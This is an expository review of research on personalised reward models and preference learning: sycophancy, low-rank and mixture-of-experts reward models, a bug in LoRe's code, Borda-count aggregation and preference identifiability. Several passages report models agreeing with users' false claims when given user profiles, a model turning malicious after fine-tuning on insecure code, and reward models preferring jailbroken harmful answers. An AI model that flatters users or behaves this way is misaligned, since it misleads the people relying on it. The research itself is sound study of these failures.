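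*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists this kind of guesswork among the risks of personalisation, under the name "essentialism and profiling". A system that guesses what people value from where they live puts them in a category they didn't choose. A wrong guess about bullet points is a nuisance, but wrongly assuming that someone wants religious advice because of her country could insult her, and she might never find out why the chatbot talks to her that way.

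The *PRISM-X* results also give developers a practical reason not to rely on demographics. Participants gave models prompted with only their demographics an average rating of 52, compared with 65 for the individually trained model, although part of the gap arose because the prompted models wrote shorter responses. Participants also found it less acceptable to infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history (53 out of 100) than to use their explicit judgements or stated preferences (74).

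### Why stop at formatting?

Movva and colleagues chose formatting partly because it is low-risk. If the estimate of a user's preference is wrong, she gets paragraphs when she wanted bullet points. They worry that personalising political or value-laden features could trap people in echo chambers, where they mostly see opinions they already hold. They also note that personalisation can fail to give users what they say they want. For example, a student may say she wants honest criticism of her essays and still vote for the response that praises them.

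The 2023 taxonomy from Kirk and colleagues describes how this could reinforce itself. Suppose a user votes for responses that share her politics, and the chatbot learns to write more of them. Soon both responses in every pair agree with her. Her votes can then no longer measure her political preference or show that she would have welcomed another view. Kirk and colleagues warn that, across many users, this could make society more polarised. A chatbot that learns to use lists can get stuck in the same way, but with much less serious consequences.

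There is now decent evidence that information about a user makes models agree when they shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguish inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, from respecting a genuine preference. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation from a different invented user also raised it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the information being about the right user.

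Even accurate and relevant memories about the user can cause errors. In a test reported in *Memadapter* (2026), adding them cut models' accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The questions came from benchmarks designed to expose such failures, which are probably less common in ordinary use. *PersistBench* (2026), one of those benchmarks, pairs neutral questions with stored memories of a user's strong beliefs, and models often repeat the belief in their answers. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether models go along with exaggerated claims about values that fit the user's profile.

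These systems give the model a description of the person, which can influence any part of its response. The selective approach is much safer because a single coefficient for prose contains no opinions for the model to agree with. Some risk remains, because if the direction for prose also captures storytelling or a reflective tone, personalising it will change more than the layout.

Limiting personalisation to formatting also won't prevent sycophancy that comes from the pooled votes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues found that the two models trained on preferences scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the two that weren't. Among responses of the same length, participants gave about two more points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy. Since one of the two trained models had no individual personalisation, the likely cause is training on votes in general.

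The danger depends on whose votes a developer uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the chosen response in Community Alignment was more agreeable than the alternative in 15.8% of comparisons and less agreeable in 14.3%, so its annotators barely favoured agreement overall. But some annotators may prefer agreement and others dislike it. A developer should test for this with a random-slopes model before personalising any feature related to agreement.

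There is less evidence of harm to users themselves. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Depending on the condition, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, knew the person's survey answers, or had no personal information. People's views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

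Akbulut and colleagues review earlier persuasion experiments, which had mixed results. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found only a small effect from tailoring political arguments. These results don't rule out echo chambers, which could take years to form. For now, the fear of echo chambers is based more on experience with social media than on studies of chatbots.

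### The case for personalising values

A model that doesn't personalise values isn't neutral, because it gives everyone the average coefficient, which reflects the majority's taste. By the estimates above, about one annotator in ten likes responses that stress sustainability, and a similar share likes cultural or spiritual reflections. A reward model with shared coefficients gives these responses lower scores even for the annotators who like them. Using Community Alignment to adjust only bullet points also ignores much of what Zhang and colleagues set out to collect.

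People can have good reasons to want a model to respect their values. The 2023 taxonomy gives the example of someone who asks for help planning a wedding. A model that assumes a Western ceremony makes a cultural choice for her. A personalised model could start from her traditions and still describe alternatives, so personalisation need not create an echo chamber.

Kirk and colleagues call deciding the limits of personalisation "inherently a normative decision", and that includes the decision to personalise only formatting. They would let users choose tone and style freely, and they suggest that models could express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values. Their proposed framework requires model providers to block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence. Providers and application developers can add their own rules, and users decide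 the rest.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguish between preferences and claims that could be wrong. This works better than a line between style and politics, which is easy to apply but misclassifies the wedding example. A model can respect a user's wish for a religious condolence, but it should correct the belief that a safe vaccine is dangerous, however often the user votes for agreement. Developers can't separate preferences from claims using votes, so they would do better to let people state the values they want respected and to learn only low-risk tastes from their votes.

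## Whether one person's preferences can be recovered from their votes

Movva and colleagues decided in advance which feature to personalise. Low-rank reward models are instead meant to learn from the votes the main ways in which people's preferences differ, and where each person falls on them. These models work well on artificial users, but the best test so far on real annotators found no benefit from the part of the model specific to each person.

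### Shared directions and personal weights

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from collaborative ranking, which uses other people's choices to fill in the gaps in one person's. The data can be pictured as a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and the user's reward for the item in each cell. Most cells are unknown because each user has compared only a few items. If every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows, the table is "low-rank", and it is enough to learn those few rows and each user's weights.

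For a language model, an item is a prompt together with a response, and no table could list them all. LoRe therefore replaces the shared rows with functions that can score any response. User $u$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_u(x, y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x, y) + w_{u,2}\,\phi_2(x, y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x, y)$$

The functions $\phi_1$ to $\phi_K$ are the same for everyone, but each user has their own weights. In the simplest version, each function measures how far a response's embedding extends along one direction.

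Suppose there are two directions, directness and playfulness. In the hot-dog example, the plain "yes" scores 2 for directness and 0 for playfulness, and the emoji reply scores 0 and 2.

| User | Weight on directness | Weight on playfulness | Reward for the plain yes | Reward for the emoji reply | Chance of choosing the plain yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 77% |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 23% |
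| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

A reward model trained on both users' votes would predict an even split, which is wrong for both of them.

LoRe learns the directions and the weights together from many users' votes, using the Bradley–Terry formula. For a new user, it keeps the directions fixed and learns only the weights, so a few votes might be enough. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose much the same design in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) adds a rule for choosing which pair to show the user next, based on how uncertain the weights still are. It also warns that for some users there may be no direction in which a personalised response beats the ordinary one.

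Barreto and colleagues explain when personal weights can help. Let $z_h$ be the chance that user $h$ prefers the first of two responses. A system that doesn't know the user can do no better than serve everyone the more popular response, which succeeds at a rate of

$$\max(\bar z,\ 1 - \bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of $z_h$ over all users. A system that knows the user succeeds at the average of $\max(z_h, 1 - z_h)$, which is never lower. If 51% of people always prefer the first response and 49% always prefer the second, knowing the user raises the success rate from 51% to 100%. But if every user picks the first response 51% of the time, knowing the user adds nothing.

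They also prove a limit on how far a model's error on the collected votes can differ from its error on the whole population. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the number of annotators $m$ grows. Collecting more votes from the same annotators can't reduce the limit to zero, because those votes contain no information about people who never took part. For a fixed number of votes, the limit is lowest when every vote comes from a different person.

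That advice is awkward for anyone fitting personal weights, because one vote reveals very little about a person's weights. The theorem covers how well results carry over to the population, not how many votes it takes to learn one person's taste. Barreto and colleagues also show that if everyone agrees, a model with personal weights can need more data than an ordinary one to do equally well.

### Separating the shared part from the personal part

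LoRe gives each user one set of weights, which combines what they have in common with other users and what is particular to them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split the two:

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x, y)$ is an embedding of 4,096 numbers taken from a Skywork reward model, the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, $\bar w$ is the set of weights common to everyone, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from those weights. In the example, $\bar w$ is (0.5, 0.5), Ana's deviation is (0.3, −0.3) and Ben's is (−0.3, 0.3). Setting every deviation to zero gives a single reward model for everybody, and the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the deviations contribute.

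Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) allows negative weights, whereas LoRe's weights must be zero or higher and add up to 1. LoRe can therefore represent a dislike of playfulness only by learning another direction that rewards seriousness.

The individual directions in RBD have no fixed meaning. Ana's weights on directness and playfulness are equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on "directness plus playfulness" and 0.3 on "directness minus playfulness". Both versions make identical predictions, so they can't be told apart from any number of votes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each shared function as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. Fitting RBD doesn't guarantee that each direction matches a distinct style, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the combined directions, $V\bar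 w$ for the population and $V(\bar w + \delta_u)$ for a user.

They tested the method on 200 annotators from Community Alignment who had each voted in English on at least 50 pairs, with a median of 225. They used 60% of the pairs for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The Skywork model on its own predicted 64.0% of the test votes correctly. RBD predicted about three percentage points more, and all of that gain came from the shared part. The personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs.

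One possible reason the personal part did not help is that the method penalises large deviations, which could have suppressed real differences. Tuning had selected the heaviest penalty for the personal part, though the settings differed by only about 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty settings, including no penalty, and the personal part did not help in any of them. The result without a penalty is less convincing than the others and hard to interpret, because the penalty on the shared part would then favour moving everything into the personal part, and the outcome depends on when training stops. Restricting the analysis to annotators with at least 200 or 250 pairs made no difference either.

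Next, they trained the model on 140 annotators and adapted it to the other 60, as a developer would for new users. The last column gives the change in percentage points.

| Votes from each new annotator | Shared part only | After adaptation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

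Adapting the weights to a new annotator's five votes lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, although the loss is no larger than the variation between runs. A developer would have done better to give each new annotator the shared weights. Five votes are easy to overinterpret, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises existing methods for treating a user's estimated weights as exact.

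PRISM, which has more people and far fewer votes from each, gave the same result. For its 1,029 participants, the shared part raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%. A direction fitted to one participant predicted that person's votes no better than one fitted to somebody else.

"Shared" here means shared within one dataset. The direction learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of the Community Alignment votes, fewer than the Skywork model predicted without that direction. This fits the conflicts between datasets that Movva and colleagues found.

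The shared preferences are also hard to put into words. In Community Alignment, the shared direction leans slightly towards confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Eldagla and colleagues represented each concept using contrasting responses written by a language model, and the result depended on which model wrote them. For repetition, two models' texts gave partly opposite directions.

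### What the planted preferences rule out

A result of zero could mean that annotators hardly differ or that the method can't detect their differences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore planted known preferences and checked whether RBD could find them.

The first test used 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. They all judged responses from the same pool of 1,200, and they disagreed about 37% of the distinct pairs. A single direction shared by all users predicted 52% of the votes, close to chance, while a separate direction for each user predicted 91%.

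The second test used the real PRISM embeddings. The researchers picked a direction, removed any existing preference along it from the votes, and planted opposite preferences in two groups of users. Accuracy was 54% without a planted preference and 83% with one, even though each user had only 15 pairs.

These tests show that the method is not simply broken. They also make it unlikely that real annotators form groups with strongly opposed preferences along some direction in the embeddings, because RBD would probably have found them.

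However, the planted preferences were much stronger than real ones are likely to be. In PRISM, the weakest planted preference was half the typical length of the difference between two responses' embeddings. With 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction typically accounts for about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of that length, so even the weakest planted preference was about 32 times the usual size. By contrast, most of the Community Alignment annotators who prefer prose to lists probably do so only mildly.

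The artificial users also must have differed mostly in one way, because RBD predicted 89% of their votes with a single direction, which some users weighted positively and others negatively. Real people may differ in several small ways. Even with the artificial users, RBD matched only about half of them to their own planted direction rather than someone else's.

Neither test shows whether the embeddings contain what real annotators care about, because the researchers defined the planted preferences within those same embeddings. The embeddings come from a reward model that gives one score for everybody, and its training may have discarded some differences of taste. RBD could also miss a preference that changes with the prompt. An annotator may want lists for recipes and prose for condolences, and the two could cancel out in a single personal direction. Eldagla and colleagues say that their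 result concerns what RBD can recover from these data, not whether individual preferences exist.

### The bug in LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues reported higher accuracy for LoRe than Eldagla and colleagues could reproduce. The released code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. The model could identify the chosen response from this difference in punctuation. The test pairs had the same fault, so testing on new pairs didn't expose it.

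After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the same as the base reward model's. They say private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the bug affected the published figures. The 98% accuracy was suspicious anyway, because people's votes are too inconsistent for any model to predict so well.

Eldagla and colleagues also corrected the code's reference direction, which came from the wrong part of the base model. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe memorised the training pairs, predicting over 99% of the training votes but only 61% of the test votes, about three percentage points below the base model.

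The comparison may somewhat understate how well LoRe can perform. Eldagla and colleagues switched off an option that pulls LoRe's directions towards the base model, and described this as the most favourable setting. Since LoRe scored below the base model, some pull towards it would probably have helped. This does not affect the finding about RBD's personal part, which comes from comparing RBD with and without that part.

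### Larger gains on constructed preferences

The most impressive gains from adapting a reward model come from Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. They use a mixture of experts, in which several small scoring functions, the experts, each give a response a score. A network called a router reads the prompt and decides how much each expert counts:

$$r(x, y) = \pi_1(x)\,r_1(x, y) + \dots + \pi_K(x)\,r_K(x, y)$$

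With ordinary training, the router gives all the experts nearly equal weight, and the experts behave similarly. Wang and colleagues added three terms to the training objective. The first favours using few experts for each prompt, the second favours using all of them about equally often overall, and the third penalises similar judgements among the experts.

The resulting sparse experts are easier to interpret. On Reddit data, 85% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert belonged to that expert's main subject area, compared with 61% for ordinary experts. But the experts specialise in kinds of prompt, such as competition maths or requests for personal advice, and don't obviously correspond to kinds of people.

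Wang and colleagues tested adaptation on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which each pair of responses comes with two criteria that favour opposite responses. They kept 20 experts fixed and retrained the router on 50 examples for each of seven criteria, including humour and scientific rigour. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 points, from 46.3% to 72.1%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points for ordinary experts. Five examples gave a gain of 14 points.

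Much of this gain comes from the model learning to reverse its usual choices for some criteria. Before adaptation, the model matched only 30% of the labels for humour, so reversing every choice would have scored 70%. Keeping or reversing the original choices for each criterion, whichever worked better, would have averaged about 69%, only three points below the adapted model's average. For creativity, reversal would have scored 71%, compared with 60% for the adapted model.

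Votes in RPR are also far more consistent than people's votes. A person who likes humour may still choose a serious answer because it is more accurate, but in RPR the humour criterion decides every vote. The experiment is therefore closer to Eldagla and colleagues' test with planted preferences than to their test on real annotators.

On PersonalLLM, a benchmark with individual users, the sparse experts gained just 2.5 points, while the ordinary experts lost 0.7. Sparse experts seem to be a better starting point for personalisation, but PersonalLLM simulates its users by combining existing reward models, so the gain isn't evidence about human annotators.

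### What the theory assumes about users

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks how much users must differ from one another for a system to learn what each of them wants. Kang measures this learning by regret, the total reward users lose over time when the system doesn't give them their best response. Kang proves that regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if the users' weights together cover every direction that could change which response is best. Otherwise, regret keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

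Intuitively, disagreement between people helps to separate the directions. If everyone gives directness and playfulness equal weight, their votes depend only on the sum of the two scores. If the model got both scores wrong but the errors cancelled out, the mistake would not show in the votes. It would show in votes from Ana and Ben, because their weights differ.

The theorem assumes that each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared functions, and that each user has one best response by a clear margin. Because it assumes this personal structure exists, it can't be used to determine whether PRISM or Community Alignment contains any. Kang's result for votes collected in advance, as in those datasets, relies on the same assumptions but not on the diversity condition, so that condition may matter less than the paper's abstract suggests.

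The simulations also had far more data per person than Eldagla and colleagues' sample, in which the median annotator had 225 pairs. Ten artificial users cast 400,000 votes, or about 40,000 each, although most of the regret came early. Kang acknowledges that the practical evidence is mixed and cites work by Rezk and colleagues (2025) in which ordinary reward models often matched or beat personalised ones.

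### Whether the findings conflict

The studies differ so much in their users, measures and models that most of their results are compatible.

| Study | Whose preferences | Data from each user | Numbers fitted to each user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues, prose or lists | Community Alignment annotators | Up to 16 conversations | 1 | AUC up by about 1.1 points |
| Eldagla and colleagues, known users | Community Alignment annotators | Median of 225 pairs | 1 to 20 | Accuracy changes by −0.1 points |
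| Eldagla and colleagues, new users | Community Alignment annotators | 5 to 50 pairs | 8 in the tuned model | Accuracy down by 0.3 to 1.2 points |
| Wang and colleagues, RPR | Seven written criteria | 50 pairs | All the router's weights | Accuracy up by 25.8 points |
| Kang, simulation | Ten artificial users | About 40,000 votes | 10 | Regret levels off |

The number of fitted values can't explain the pattern alone. Wang and colleagues fitted the most values, yet they had the largest gain. Their router reads a prompt's embedding and has 128 hidden units, which means several hundred thousand weights. Fitting that many weights to 50 examples works when the examples all follow one rule, but it would be much riskier with 50 inconsistent votes from a person.

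The two results on Community Alignment are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same dataset. They differ partly because they use different measures. Accuracy changes only when a model predicts a different winner, while AUC can also improve when the model becomes more confident about the right pairs. If an annotator's personal weight lowers the predicted chance of choosing a list from 70% to 55%, the model still predicts the list, so accuracy stays the same.

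This probably isn't the whole explanation. If the models' scores are roughly normally distributed, a 1.1-point gain in AUC corresponds to a gain of about 0.8 points in accuracy. RBD's personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, with a spread of about 0.2, so a gain of 0.8 should have been visible.

One possible reason is the choice of annotators. Movva and colleagues learned their shared weight for prose from less active annotators, then adapted it to more active ones. If active annotators as a group feel differently about prose, part of the gain came from correcting the shared weight to match that group's average. Eldagla and colleagues trained the shared part on active annotators, so their personal part had no such error to correct.

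Individual preferences are also easier to recover when the relevant feature is known in advance. Movva and colleagues already knew which feature divided annotators most, whereas RBD has to find the relevant directions among 4,096 dimensions. The directions it fitted for individual users were almost identical to the one shared by all the annotators. A real preference about formatting could be too weak for RBD to separate from noise.

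Running the single-feature method on Eldagla and colleagues' 200 annotators and reporting both accuracy and AUC would show which explanation is right. So far, the evidence supports small personal differences in a feature that researchers have already identified, but not the broader claim that a few votes reveal a person's preferences in general. The small benefit of individual training in *PRISM-X* is consistent with this.

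### Juries of modelled annotators

Whether one person's preferences can be recovered from their votes matters for a proposal to have models of people vote on their behalf. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes fitting a low-rank reward model to each of many annotators and using a selection of these models as a jury. A language model writes several candidate responses, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As society's values change, developers would collect a small number of new votes and fit weights for new jurors, keeping the reward model's directions fixed.

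The system is attractive because people could inspect and debate how it combines conflicting preferences. In an ordinary reward model, that step happens out of sight during training. Freedman cites an earlier finding that ten comparisons are enough to learn a user's weights, which would make it very easy to add new jurors.

So far, Freedman has tested the method only on artificial annotators representing the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with hand-written weights on six moral dimensions such as care, loyalty and authority. The fitted jurors ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the true preferences. The choice of voting rule made little difference when all the jurors came from one century, and more when the jury was mixed. The test was made easier by giving the method the six dimensions in advance and by using annotators who differed strongly on them.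 Eldagla and colleagues, who include Freedman, had neither advantage when they used real votes.

Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,d}{2}$$

where $\omega$ is the number of recruitment periods from which the jury draws, and $d$ is the most that the population's values can shift from one period to the next. Sampling error arises because a jury is only a small part of the population, and it shrinks as the jury grows. Estimation error is the average distance between each juror's fitted preferences and the real person's.

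Estimation error is the serious problem if the personal part of each model is close to zero. Every juror then has roughly the average person's preferences, so the error is largest for people with unusual views, whom the jury is supposed to represent. Adding more jurors doesn't reduce this error. Thirty jurors would vote almost identically, and an observer could mistake this for agreement among thirty people.

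Similar jurors would also weaken one of the proposal's safety arguments. Freedman suggests that a diverse jury is harder to exploit than a single reward model, because the other jurors dilute any one juror's flaws. They can't do that if they all have the same flaws. Even jurors with different weights share the same embeddings and directions, so a fault in either would affect every vote.

Before using a jury, a developer can check whether each juror's model predicts that juror's held-out votes better than another juror's model does. The models that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM and Community Alignment would fail this test.

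## What a choice between two responses leaves undetermined

In Community Alignment, stressing environmental sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the annotators describe their politics as centre or left, so Movva and colleagues doubted that the annotators didn't care about the environment, and looked at the response pairs.

In one pair, the user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning response suggests a classic black tuxedo, and the losing one recommends renting or buying second-hand because it is better for the environment. In another, a beginner wants to build a website, and the losing response starts with finding a web host that uses renewable energy. The annotators probably disliked the losing responses because the users hadn't asked about the environment. Community Alignment may contain many such pairs, since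 an instruction to write responses with diverse values can produce environmental advice on unrelated questions.

Movva and colleagues based this explanation on reading examples and didn't test it. One of their three published examples fits it poorly because the losing response is on topic. The user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and the response cites concern about commuting and carbon emissions. The effect also varies with annotators' politics and country, so their views on the environment may have played a part. However, one annotator gave a restaurant's sustainable ingredients as a reason for choosing a response about paella in Barcelona.

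A reward model trained on these votes could learn to mark down responses that stray from the question, or to mark down any response about sustainability. Suppose only three of 100 relevant pairs come from prompts about the environment. The two rules make the same prediction on the other 97, so the votes provide little evidence about which rule is right. If the model learns the second rule, it will give low scores to good answers when someone asks how to cut their household's emissions. Developers who know about this risk can collect more pairs in which the user asks about the environment.

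### Mild majorities and strong minorities

More pairs would not help with information that a vote never records, such as how much the choice matters to the voter. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A and 40% strongly prefer response B:

| Group | Value of A to each person | Value of B to each person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

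If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the votes, although B is much better on average.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its users' votes. Most of the users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a minor annoyance but leaves poorer students without information they need to afford college.

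The user's income is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects votes but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is usually hidden context too, and so are the instructions the annotator was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula combines votes from different hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average, over the other responses, of its chance of winning:

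$$BC(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } \Pr(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The reward model ranks responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair compared equally often, so the result holds only approximately for a real reward model.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are only two responses, but adding a third can change which of the first two scores higher, even if nobody changes their mind about those two. The table extends the example with each of two possible third responses in turn, and gives each response's average win rate against the other two.

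| Third response, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority likes it least; the minority prefers it to A but not to B | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Everyone considers it a slightly worse version of A | 80% | 40% | 30% |

B scores higher than A in the first case and much lower in the second. The responses a developer happens to generate can therefore affect how the reward model settles a disagreement, as well as which preferences the dataset can measure.

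The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the first case, the majority could make A win by voting for C over B, even though they like C least. This would lower B's average to 40%. One dishonest annotator among thousands would make little difference, but a small group can matter when it supplies most of the votes, as about twenty workers did at one stage of HH-RLHF.

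Divisive responses can do particularly badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options with average values from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth the same to everyone, while those above were worth double their average to half the people and nothing to the rest. An option with an average value of 0.9 should have ranked among the best, but it has the same Borda count as an option that everyone values at 0.4. The scores the model learned in the simulation closely followed the Borda count.

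Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that votes do rank responses by average value if people's departures from the average follow the same well-behaved pattern for every response. That condition could roughly hold for two similar answers to a factual question, but it fails in the example above, where people disagree much more about A than about B.

Inconsistent voting can help too, because people with weak preferences waver more. If each person in the first table voted according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority would choose A only 52% of the time and the minority 27% of the time, so B would win 58% of all votes. But this relies on an assumption about how much people waver. With one vote per pair, a developer can't tell whether an even split comes from people who hardly care or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences.

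No method can recover the average from votes in every case. If the minority valued A at 0.8 and B at 0.9, instead of 0 and 1, and people always voted for what they prefer, every vote would stay the same. But A would now have the higher average, at 0.92 compared with 0.90. An algorithm that uses only votes must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Developers also have to decide whether they should want the average. Averaging requires a common scale for different people's feelings, which PRISM's slider ratings don't guarantee. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A majority vote is probably good enough for emojis, but in the Pell Grant example the developer needs to know who would be worse off and by how much.

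### Detecting disagreement in pooled votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response and sets the chance that $a$ beats $b$ at

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. A large $\sigma$ suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response. In another version, the model learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

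They tested both on HH-RLHF, where some workers voted for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the first version trained on the helpfulness votes alone, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores. That share was 77% for the harmlessness votes alone and fell to 53% when the two sets of votes were combined. The method had detected that the votes followed conflicting instructions, without labels showing which instruction each vote followed.

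They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
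| Ordinary, harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined votes | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of fixed scores, combined votes | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using only the bottom of each range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range made the model safer only when each response was judged by the bottom 1% of its range. This penalises responses that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. Such caution is useful when the disagreement is about safety, but it would favour bland, inoffensive responses when the disagreement is about humour or politics.

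### Several reasons for the same vote

A single annotator's votes can be ambiguous even when nobody disagrees. In the hot-dog example, suppose that the plain yes is one unit more direct than the other reply and has one unit less of emojis. Three annotators with different tastes would then be equally likely to choose it:

| What the annotator cares about | Weight on directness | Weight on emojis | Chance of choosing the plain yes | Chance of choosing a reply with one unit less of emojis, if both are equally direct |
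|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| Emojis | 0 | −1 | 73% | 73% |
| Both | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 62% |

If direct replies in the dataset always have fewer emojis by the same amount, the votes will fit all three annotators equally well, no matter how many are collected. Distinguishing the annotators requires a pair of responses that doesn't follow this pattern.

The problem is far worse with embeddings. Wojtowicz and colleagues represent each option with 4,096 numbers. After 20 choices, there are at least 4,076 independent ways to change a person's weights without changing the model's predictions for any of those choices. People handle this kind of ambiguity with common sense, which the Bradley–Terry formula lacks. For example, when a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we suspect that she wanted small classes, and we don't consider that Brown comes first alphabetically.

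A developer who only wants to predict votes on similar pairs doesn't need to know the true reason for each vote, and can use any explanation that predicts them well. But when developers train a language model on the votes, a wrong explanation changes how the model writes. Even a constitution that lists the correct reasons may not determine the next choice, because different ways of applying it can favour different responses.

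Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it began to behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. The model learned from examples rather than from choices between two responses, but the difficulty is similar. The training data was consistent with both "write bad code" and "be malicious", and the developers found out which the model had learned only when they tested it on something else.

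Developers can narrow the possibilities with counterfactual tests, but testing people this way means collecting new votes on the edited responses.

### Wants and mistakes

Suppose an annotator keeps choosing confident answers that turn out to be wrong. She may like confidence, or she may want the truth and mistake confidence for knowledge. A more confident model gives her what she wants if she likes confidence, but exploits her mistake if she wants the truth.

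Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. For someone who always picks the reply with emojis, at least three explanations fit:

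| Reward for emojis | Planner |
|---|---|
| Positive | Always picks the option with the higher reward |
| Negative | Always picks the option with the lower reward |
| None | Always picks emojis, whatever the reward |

Any reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. More observations won't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

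The paper's main contribution is to show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so a person's true wants and their exact opposites are about equally simple.

The third explanation may be simpler than the truth, since it leaves out wants. A realistic account has to describe many particular errors. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments.

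In practice, developers train chatbots on the assumption that annotators usually choose what they value more. The Bradley–Terry formula includes this assumption, which rules out the theory that annotators always choose what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because it concerns what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing sensibly. People rely on similar assumptions when they judge one another, and they often agree, so the problem isn't hopeless.

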